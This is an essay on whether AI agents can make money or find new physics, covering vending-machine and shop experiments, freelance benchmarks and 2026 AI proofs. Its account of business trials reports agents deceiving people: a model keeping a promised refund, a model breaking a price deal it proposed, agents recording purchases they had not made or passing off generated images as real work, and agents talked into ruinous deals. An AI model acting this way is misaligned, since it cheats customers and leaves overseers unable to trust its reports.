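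AIXI is uncomputable, and the proof is short. AIXI requires the length of the shortest program that produces any given string of digits. Suppose a program could compute that length. A short program could then use it to check strings one after another until it found one that no program under a billion bits can produce, and print that string. But this short program is itself under a billion bits, and it has just produced the string. So no program can compute the shortest length for every string.

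Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, mentions a related limit that applies to any machine that predicts. Take a program that guesses the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Build a sequence by running the program and always writing down the digit it did *not* guess. The sequence follows a simple rule, and the program gets every digit wrong. Every predictor that actually runs therefore has a blind spot, and only an ideal that nobody can run escapes. (This could matter a little for "make money". A rival who owned a copy of the same trading machine could try something similar against it.)

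But the argument fails because a machine can carry out orders despite having blind spots. MIRI ranks predictors of coin flips by how general they are. The least general is a rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is perfect only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to a coin with any bias. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence alternates. The most general predictor is an uncomputable ideal. Nobody can reach that ideal, but this doesn't limit how general the predictors below it can be, and Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations.

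Approximation can still require a great deal of computation. The general learners in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) do well on every structured problem of the kind it studies, but they are computable only in the limit, because their answers eventually settle down but no general procedure can determine when they have. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even ordinary planning problems can become intractable in the worst case. But the worst case is not typical. The travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities is notoriously hard in general, yet Wolpert describes how thousands of person-years of research have produced methods that suit the versions people care about.

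Alexander Kruel, a critic of predictions about AI, wrote in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that AIXI is as far from real general intelligence as a Turing machine with an infinite tape is from a supercomputer. He is right that the theory doesn't show how to build a general intelligence. But supercomputers work without an infinite tape, and the agents of 2026 work without calculating shortest programs. AIXI's uncomputability rules out only a perfect general agent, though it suggests that approximating one may need a lot of computation.

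### Can a mind build something better than itself?

Hall's paper takes up an old suspicion among AI researchers, the "bootstrap fallacy". Researchers had spent decades building programs that were supposed to learn and improve without limit, but each had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls *universality*, at which a program can improve itself indefinitely and below which its improvement stalls.

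He gives three arguments against universality. First, animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, and people may have a ceiling too. Second, every attempted program has stalled. Third, a learner needs a built-in bias to learn quickly, but a stronger bias narrows the range of things it can learn.

On the other side, Hall points out that living cells reproduce themselves, so self-reproduction is possible even though no factory can do it. Evolution continued past single-celled life, where one might have expected it to stall. People and chimpanzees have nearly the same genes, yet there are about 100,000 chimpanzees, while people live all over the planet. Hall finds the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. A single scientist has limited memory, gets set in their ways and dies, but the community keeps trying out different biases, drops the ones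 that fail, and shows no sign of an upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organise them as a scientific community.

On Hall's account, universality is possible, but the average person may fall just short of it. He wonders whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would take off. The first possibility matters more for machines that take orders, because they need not improve themselves. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on new hardware would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, and research and write one in two or three hours.

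Chollet made a stronger version of the ceiling argument. He wrote that no individual could build a human-level AI, because that takes a whole civilisation, and so no single AI will build a better one either. MIRI answers that the general rule behind this is false. People had studied Go for centuries, with books, schools and masters, but in 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. None of its engineers could play at that level, but they could design a process that learned to play and check the result by counting wins. So people can evidently build a machine that is better than them at something without understanding how it does it. It is less clear whether they can build one that is better than them at building AI, since nobody can score an AI researcher the way a computer scores a game of Go.

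Hall also called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI and predicted that the first human-level systems would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming instead turned out to be one of the things AI agents do best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. His other reasons, that theories take time to develop and that early versions are full of bugs, have held up better.

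### Does discovery depend too much on luck?

Kruel's essay compares intelligence to a searchlight. The argument, put in order, goes like this:

1. The biggest discoveries are unknown unknowns, things nobody knew to look for.
2. Finding them takes luck, because nobody can aim at them.
3. More intelligence makes the searchlight brighter, but each discovery may also push the next one further away.
4. So more intelligence need not bring discoveries any closer together.

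Kruel grants that intelligence has advantages over blind evolution. It can think ahead, run experiments on purpose and copy other people's solutions. He doubts that these add up to much where real novelty is concerned, and he gives flight as an example. After a century of engineering, no aircraft matches a dragonfly for efficiency and manoeuvrability. (Aircraft do carry people across oceans, which dragonflies don't, so it depends on what one wants from flight.)

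The argument is compatible with a machine finding new physics. If discovery is partly luck, a machine can be lucky too, and it can make more attempts. Suppose one experiment in 10,000 turns up something nobody was looking for. A researcher who runs twenty experiments a year will wait 500 years on average for such a discovery, while a million copies of an equally clever machine, each running twenty a year, will make 2,000 a year. If discoveries then became ten times rarer, the machines would still make 200 a year.

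That calculation is too favorable to the machines for two reasons. Somebody has to pay for twenty million experiments, and a million copies of one model may all have the same ideas and so keep trying the same things. Kruel suggests that the noisiness of human brains may help people discover things by letting them get distracted and stray from their original line of thought. If he is right, identical machines would be worse at discovery than one would expect from their number, and their owners would want to make them differ.

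The part of Kruel's argument that still stands is a doubt: discoveries might become harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. This belongs with the evidence on diminishing returns to research, because it challenges whether progress would accelerate, not whether a general-purpose machine is possible.

One of his supporting examples no longer holds. He asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a commenter under the essay later pointed out that one since has. But chess has no unknown unknowns, because the rules define every legal position. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are a harder test of his view, though mathematicians had already stated many of those problems, so the machines were told what to look for.

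### People as proof that it can be done

People are the obvious reason to think that a machine could carry out open-ended orders. Investors tell a founder to make money, and a university pays a physicist to find something new. The argument needs three premises:

1. People and firms carry out open-ended orders.
2. People, and the firms they make up, are physical systems.
3. Whatever one physical system can do, a system that people build could do too.

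People and firms do carry out open-ended orders, but not reliably, and hardly anybody is good at both business and physics. A firm comes closer to working in any field because it can hire people with the skills it lacks. One comment under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module may be a module for acquiring skills, which a firm does by hiring. Firms show that limited minds can do more together than any of them could alone, but not that the work can go on without people, since people do all the thinking in a firm.

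Combining many people's thinking has limits. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with guidance from four strong players. MIRI attributes their loss to human speech, which it says is too slow to join many brains into a better one. Machines could exchange information much faster, though nobody knows how much of the problem that would fix.

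Few people in this debate dispute that brains are physical, but they disagree about whether engineers could copy what brains do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of mathematics, that for any consistent machine capable of arithmetic there is a truth that people can see and the machine cannot prove. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's reply that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If brains rely on some process that computers lack, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process. John Searle objected that a program might behave intelligently without understanding anything, but the owner of a machine ordered to make money needs only the behaviour. The premise that engineers could build a general-purpose machine therefore holds, provided "could" means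 at some time, at some price and in some material.

The existence of human beings doesn't show that language models are the right basis for a general-purpose machine, or that the machine would be cheap. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and another ten to become expert. A mind also needs a culture to learn from, and Chollet points to children raised in the wild, who never acquired language afterwards. Machines can read a good deal of our culture, but the computer designer Jeff Hawkins argues that training in each field will still take them time. Nor do human beings show that anything can exceed human ability, though AlphaGo Zero has done so in Go.

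The physicist David Deutsch argues from the same premises that one more kind of general intelligence is nothing special, because "we already have billions of humans". Those billions have produced economic growth of about 3 percent a year, which is far from a Singularity-like phase. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that machines, unlike people, are fast and easy to copy. This reply assumes that each copy is cheap to run and succeeds often enough to justify its cost, and the existence of humans is not evidence for either assumption.

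## How well do AI systems make money when simply told to?

Several firms have given AI agents real money and told them to earn more, which gives direct evidence on whether such machines can pay for themselves. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for measuring this, which was to give an AI $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months".

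Suleyman wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its written conversation from a person's. Chatbots had become so good at conversation that he thought passing no longer revealed much. Information Age quotes him as asking instead whether a machine is "capable of making a meaningful impact in the world". The machine would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics firms, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign with minimal oversight. Attempts at the time were far more modest. In March 2023 the writer Jackson Fall gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a budget of $100 and told it to be an entrepreneur. It told Fall to buy a cheap web address and set up a site that earned commission on eco-friendly products.

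Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, while a spreadsheet that picked mutual funds would pass it, given enough time. The test's deadline rules out the spreadsheet, since money growing at 8 percent a year takes about 30 years to grow tenfold. Luck is harder to rule out. If fifty agents each staked $100,000 on a bet that pays tenfold one time in ten, about five would pass, so a single success would mean little unless we knew how many attempts had failed.

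Suleyman expected an AI to pass his test of turning $100,000 into $1 million within two years, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). In January 2026, by then the head of Microsoft's AI division, he still described it as a milestone to watch for and had added the word "legally", according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

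### Vending machines, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, has run many of the experiments that put an agent in charge of a business. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the second version of its vending machine simulation, Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the day, the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat, and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the money left after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

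Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017 running a vending machine business, Google's Gemini 3 $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a later test, the best of three models whose machines competed on the same simulated street. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the rivals in the later test were other strong models. Progress has not been steady. In May, Andon Labs rated Claude Opus 4.8 much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

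Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the standard version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That figure is a calculation ($206 a day for 302 days) rather than a human player's score. If it is roughly right, the agents still miss most of the money they could make. Still, turning $500 into $11,182 is a 22-fold return, more than Suleyman asks for. But one machine can sell only so many drinks a day, so the same agent with $100,000 would not finish the year with $2 million.

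Tests with real vending machines soon followed the first simulations. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which staff called Claudius, was told "to generate profits" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to Willison's *Project Vend*. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. By August 2025, agents were running seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking.

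Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports better results than the first phase. It covers shops in San Francisco, New York and London, which ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then on 4.5. By the end, few weeks made a loss. The newer models explain only part of the improvement. Staff also changed the inventory system so that it always showed what each item had cost, and they made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counts these enforced checks among the most effective changes.

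A second agent, which the staff installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite the chief executive, since both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. People still approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals.

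By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was saying of the AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has an interest in saying so, and he gave no financial accounts. He also said that agents do better in simpler businesses and that the vending machine is the best case.

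### Shops with rent and staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 in an account, a debit card, and a single order to turn the money into a profitable business, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They told reporters at the outset that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026).

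By mid-August the shop's balance was $61,186, according to The Indian Express's *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which draws on a report in TIME. A month later, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) put total revenue at about $20,000 and the bill for the AI model at about the same amount. Revenue therefore roughly covered the model, leaving almost nothing for goods, premises or staff.

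Those figures probably understate the loss. If the shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent about $60,000. The AI cost $20,000 and five months' rent cost $37,500, which leaves $2,500 for five months of stock and wages. That is too little for a shop with up to three employees, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills from another account.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000. Andon Labs hoped that one-off setup costs explained the gap, which is reasonable for a café's first month, though they are a weaker explanation for the purchase of 3,000 rubber gloves.

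Mona and Luna did impressive work setting up their businesses. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Luna did about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and told one puzzled applicant that it had no face. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, thinks Luna can do each task a shop requires but lacks "a strategic element", according to Retail Owners Institute. For example, Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, which normally sells for $25.

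### Earning a living as a freelancer

An agent without a shop can still make money by doing paid work for clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to measure whether agents could do this. It uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost clients more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

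When the benchmark came out, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's score and more than twice GPT-5.5's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise came from a better set-up. Each agent had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its drafts until the first agent fixed them.

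A freelancer who satisfied fewer than one client in six would soon go out of business, but an agent can try far more jobs than a person. Whether that is profitable depends on the cost of a failed attempt. The average project was worth about $580, so an agent that succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects would earn about $92 per attempt if it did equally well on cheap and expensive jobs. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. Many projects would have cost less, so the margin might be slightly positive or clearly negative. The margin should improve as models get cheaper, even if the success rate stays the same.

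The projects also leave out much of what a business does. A client had already decided what they wanted, written it down and agreed a price, whereas an agent told to "make money" would have to find the clients first. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in benchmarks of this kind are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

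On these projects, agents did not do worse on work that took people longer, which complicates the time-horizon measure that METR uses. An agent can finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music. We therefore can't judge how hard it would be for a machine to run a business for a year from the 2,000 hours a person might spend on it.

### What keeps going wrong

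The same few failures recur in almost all of these trials, and newer models have made unequal progress on them.

AI agents can now run a simulated vending business for a year without falling apart, but in real businesses their most common failure is still losing track of their work. Mona reordered supplies because its earlier orders had dropped out of the text it could see. Memory was not its only problem, since it also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference, lost track of several, and then bought everything the night before.

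The improvement is clearer in how well agents resist being talked into bad deals. In late 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal took over a Claudius machine with a starting balance of $1,000. They got it to give away its stock, and Futurism lists a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among the purchases that ruined it. Half a year later, a Fortune editor sent Vendo a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff, and the agent rejected it. But the progress is fragile. According to a post by Andon Labs' founder that Backlist collected, Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on Vending-Bench partly because it stood up poorly to hostile agents.

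Luna showed a milder form of the same weakness with its own employees, approving every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in his tests. Ruthlessness brings its own dangers, though. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, promised a simulated customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money.

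AI agents still invent facts, but the inventions reported in 2026 are smaller and easier to miss than an earlier agent's claim about wearing a blue blazer. Luna offered to send an employee money through a payment app on which it had no account. Vendo recorded purchases it had not made. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of the design. It made the picture with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured mass.

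AI systems are not yet reliable judges of the quality of AI work. When the Center for AI Safety replaced its human judges with an automated one, the automated judge accepted about 2.9 times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. An agent working alone would have a similar problem judging whether its own work was good enough to sell.

### Who ran Andon Market?

Andon Market is the best documented of these businesses, so it shows most clearly how much of the work the machine did. Petersson has said his company's AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers, but Backlund says people always oversee the high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人*. The published details fit Backlund's description better.

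| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To open a physical shop, and where | The founders |
| What to sell, and at what price | Luna |
| Whom to hire | Luna, though Andon Labs is the legal employer |
| Daily orders and shifts | Luna, with corrections from staff |
| To dismiss an employee | Luna recommended it after prompting, and Andon Labs carried it out |
| Which AI model runs the shop | Andon Labs, which has changed it several times |

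Luna has only ever run a shop, so its case does not test the ability to work in any field, one of the five conditions for a machine that carries out open-ended orders. The order did give Luna an aim without a method, but only within limits. The founders had already signed a $7,500 lease, which a machine free to choose might well have avoided.

Luna devised a strategy, a boutique themed "high tech meets slow life", but it has been much worse at detecting that the strategy doesn't work. The shop was still selling a $48 book in September, when it had been losing money for months.

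Luna also carries out much of the plan itself, from bank payments to supplier emails, while people unlock the door, stock the shelves and talk to customers. Such hired help is allowed, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that one clerk told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores instructions, and Luna repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover.

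The condition of no further human input was clearly not met, as the dismissal shows. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a handbook with rules on lateness but had lost track of it, and answered each late arrival with some version of "no problem". Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the handbook. Luna then proposed a verbal warning, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* A staff member replied that there had already been several conversations about lateness and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that. Petersson conceded to TIME that the question was a leading one.

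That is help with deciding what to do, which counts against a machine's independence. The lab runs a second system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks them, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Staff have stepped in several times over labour law.

Luna's post *On Running a Real Business*, from the shop's first two weeks, gives a more flattering account. It lists tinned seafood, greeting cards and shift changes among the decisions that no human approved first. That may be accurate, and it would show a fair amount of independence. But a language model's description of its own autonomy is weak evidence, and the post was written to answer critics. The number of hours people spend on Luna each week would be better evidence, but Andon Labs has not published it.

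### Why a simulated profit counts for less

Models have made good profits in Vending-Bench since early 2026, while the shop and the café have lost money. This is partly because vending machines are an easier business. The simulated business pays $2 a day for its location, while Andon Market's lease costs about $250 a day.

A simulation also includes only the problems its designers thought of. During Project Vend, an employee offered Claudius a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the deal until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Few programmers would think to include that law in a vending simulator. Simulated customers also follow a formula, so an agent can make money by working out the formula, without understanding real customers. An agent might behave differently if it detected that the customers were simulated.

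Simulations have the advantage of being repeatable. Five runs under the same conditions give better evidence than one shop in one neighbourhood about which of two models is better. Simulations are therefore useful for ranking models and spotting declines in performance like Opus 4.8's, but much less useful for predicting what any model would earn.

Real profits can mislead too. Anthropic's employees bought from Claudius partly for the fun of trying to trick it, and according to Luna's post, curiosity about the AI brought in some of its customers. A profit would be convincing if the accounts included rent, wages, computing and the hours people spent on corrections, and if customers kept coming after the novelty wore off.

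### What happens when everybody gives the same order

Suppose an agent finds a phone stand that it can buy for $4 and sell for $15, and clears $3,000 a month. Then ninety-nine other people tell copies of the same model to make money. The copies search the same websites, reason in much the same way and open much the same shop. With sales split among a hundred shops, each would clear about $30 a month even at the original price. The sellers would also undercut one another to win customers, until the price barely covered the stand, delivery and running the agent.

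This happened on a small scale on the simulated street where Claude Opus 5 came out ahead. The models all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). Giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin could win it most of the customers. The others then had the same reason to charge $2.13, and 64 one-cent cuts from $2.14 would bring the price to $1.50, where nobody makes a profit. A lasting price agreement would prevent this at the customers' expense, but price-fixing is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

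Profits last longer where the seller has something that rivals can't copy, such as a good location, a patent or a name that people trust. A widely available AI model provides none of these. The model's owner would have to supply them, and might then do nearly as well with a human manager.

The money that the sellers lose mostly goes to their customers. If the price of the phone stand falls from $15 to $6, buyers are better off and more people own one, even though hardly anybody makes a living from selling them. So the profits of money-making agents are a poor guide to how much the agents add to the economy. Profits could be close to zero while output rose quickly, and an agent could grow rich by winning bets against other traders while producing nothing.

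In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company it is given. If it works, the first few owners to use it in each line of business should do much better than the thousandth. Similarly, a machine that passed Suleyman's test one year could fail it the next without becoming less capable, because by then it would be competing with copies of itself.

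## Can AI systems find new physics when simply told to?

No single number, such as a bank balance, shows whether a machine has carried out the order "find new physics," and people disagree about what the order means. It can mean at least four things, each with its own test of success.

| Task | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a mathematical fact about a known theory | Show that the equations for the nuclear forces define a consistent theory | A proof, which a computer can check |
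| Derive a new consequence of a known theory | Find a formula for one kind of particle collision | A second calculation by another route |
| Extract a law from data | Infer the force between dust grains from a film of their motion | Predictions of measurements that played no part in the fitting |
| Propose a new law | State how gravity behaves at distances far smaller than an atom | An experiment whose outcome nobody knew beforehand |

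Particle physicists usually keep the phrase "new physics" for new laws and new particles. The results that made headlines in 2026 were mostly proofs.

### Proofs about known theories

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the weak and strong nuclear forces, and its predictions match experiments very closely. Those predictions rely on approximations, however, and nobody had shown that the exact theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Doing so is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The other half, which OpenAI's proof leaves open, is to prove a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero.

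The announcement, which the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, dates the written proof to 9 September and a version in the programming language Lean to 16 October. A Lean proof spells out every step so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check that each follows from the ones before it. OpenAI then gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross, who declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Their main job was to check that the million or so lines of Lean code state the right theorem. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

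In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee members Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the earlier human work the proof rests on had not received proper credit. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He calls the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts it will change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because it fits the data.

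Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes this kind of existence proof. The excluded kind shows that ever finer approximations to the theory must have some limit, but establishes too little about that limit. A commenter under his earlier post warns that somebody might construct, in a very complicated way, a theory whose particles never interact and mistake it for Yang–Mills theory. The committee judged that OpenAI's theorem does match the first half of the problem. The dispute is about which statement the model proved, and Lean can't settle that. Woit has a stronger case against OpenAI's accompanying claim to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the current theory of particles and their forces other than gravity. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he points out that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential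 part of the Standard Model.

Seven weeks before the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the equations of fluid motion, a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, a point at which the equations break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that 10,000 agents did the work. If they all ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work for one agent. OpenAI's account, reproduced in *openai solved the navier stokes millennium prize problem*, adds that people gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof. According to Scientific American, the agents used an approach originally developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The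 result is about the equations rather than real water, which consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it long before anything becomes infinite.

The best-known result from Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, is also a theorem rather than a new physical law. In early November its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is half named, wrote that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

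People play a larger part in some of this work. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, used the company's GPT-6 Astra to work on a problem with the weak force. Physicists often calculate by replacing continuous space with a grid of points, but for fifty years nobody has had a fully satisfactory grid version of the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes how Craig proposed the strategy, which went through several rounds with Astra and outside experts before Astra led the final proof. Astra also carried out the checks that Craig and his colleagues proposed, some of them in Lean.

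Lean doesn't cover everything either. OpenAI's large release of mathematics in October included a proof of the ionisation conjecture, that an atom can hold only a limited number of surplus electrons, however heavy its nucleus. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of that release, the proof uses a new technique, which considers hypothetical blurred measurements of the electrons' positions and calculates the energy needed to obtain that information. But only companion results have Lean versions, so specialists must check the main argument themselves.

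### New consequences of known theories

An early success involved gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists calculate the likelihood of a collision's outcome from a quantity called an amplitude. The Harvard theorist Andrew Strominger was stuck on a conjecture about certain gluon amplitudes, and in early 2026 he took it to OpenAI. He chose it because several collaborators had failed to resolve it, but it was clear enough to give to a machine. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a stronger internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week checking the proof by hand and writing it up, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

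By autumn, such calculations had become routine. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for results they had never published, each about a day's work for a leading expert, so that no model could have seen the answers. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90 percent of the 50 problems. When Raju's team showed it the official solutions to the others, Astra found subtle errors in them, and its final score was 49. Each correct answer followed a single prompt and cost less than $3 on average. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere had a similar experience with older tests. They went through 250 answers that graders had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

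How much AI calculation speeds up physics depends on how much of a physicist's work is calculation. One physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to recreate the core of a doctoral thesis that had taken him a year and 500 pages of working. But Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that he is about 95 percent finished by the time he has a calculation to do, because most of his work is deciding what to do. If so, a machine that calculated instantly would save him only about 5 percent of his effort.

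### Laws from data, and machines in the laboratory

*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, published in 2025 by Yu and colleagues at Emory University, describes a modest but convincing case of a machine extracting a law. The group tracked grains of dust floating in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and trained a neural network to infer the forces between the grains from their paths. In the results, one grain can attract another that repels it. The results also contradicted common assumptions about how much charge the grains carry. To check the network, the group inferred the grains' masses in two independent ways and got consistent answers. The physicists chose the question, ran the experiment and built known symmetries into the network. The law also applies only to dust in a plasma, so it adds no new basic force.

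AI systems have also begun to run experiments. Logan Wright of Yale wants to build experiments in which a machine controls every input and output, so that a model that "interacts with the world through language and code only" can run them. In one, Anthropic's Claude fires laser pulses of different shapes at rubidium atoms and collects the data. The News International reports that Claude does a week of human work in a night, and that people can send it suggestions from a phone.

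Other systems design equipment. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* describes programs that arrange lenses, lasers, mirrors and detectors into set-ups more precise than human designs. At Fermilab, AI adjusts the controls of Mu2e, an experiment that looks for muons turning into electrons. Detecting this would be new physics in the strict sense, because under the Standard Model it is too rare for any instrument to detect. The people who designed Mu2e would deserve the credit for knowing where to look.

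### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 is by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI. Einstein's theory of general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Applying quantum mechanics to it in the usual way gives infinite answers that nobody knows how to remove. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) tries to avoid them.

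1. Take a region of spacetime whose boundary consists of two cones of light rays, one spreading from an earlier event and one converging on a later event.
2. Einstein's equations restrict the values that gravity can take on that boundary. Solve those restrictions first, with ordinary non-quantum mathematics, so that only freely varying quantities remain.
3. Turn the remaining quantities into quantum ones.
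4. Join neighbouring regions by adding up over every possible state of the boundary they share.

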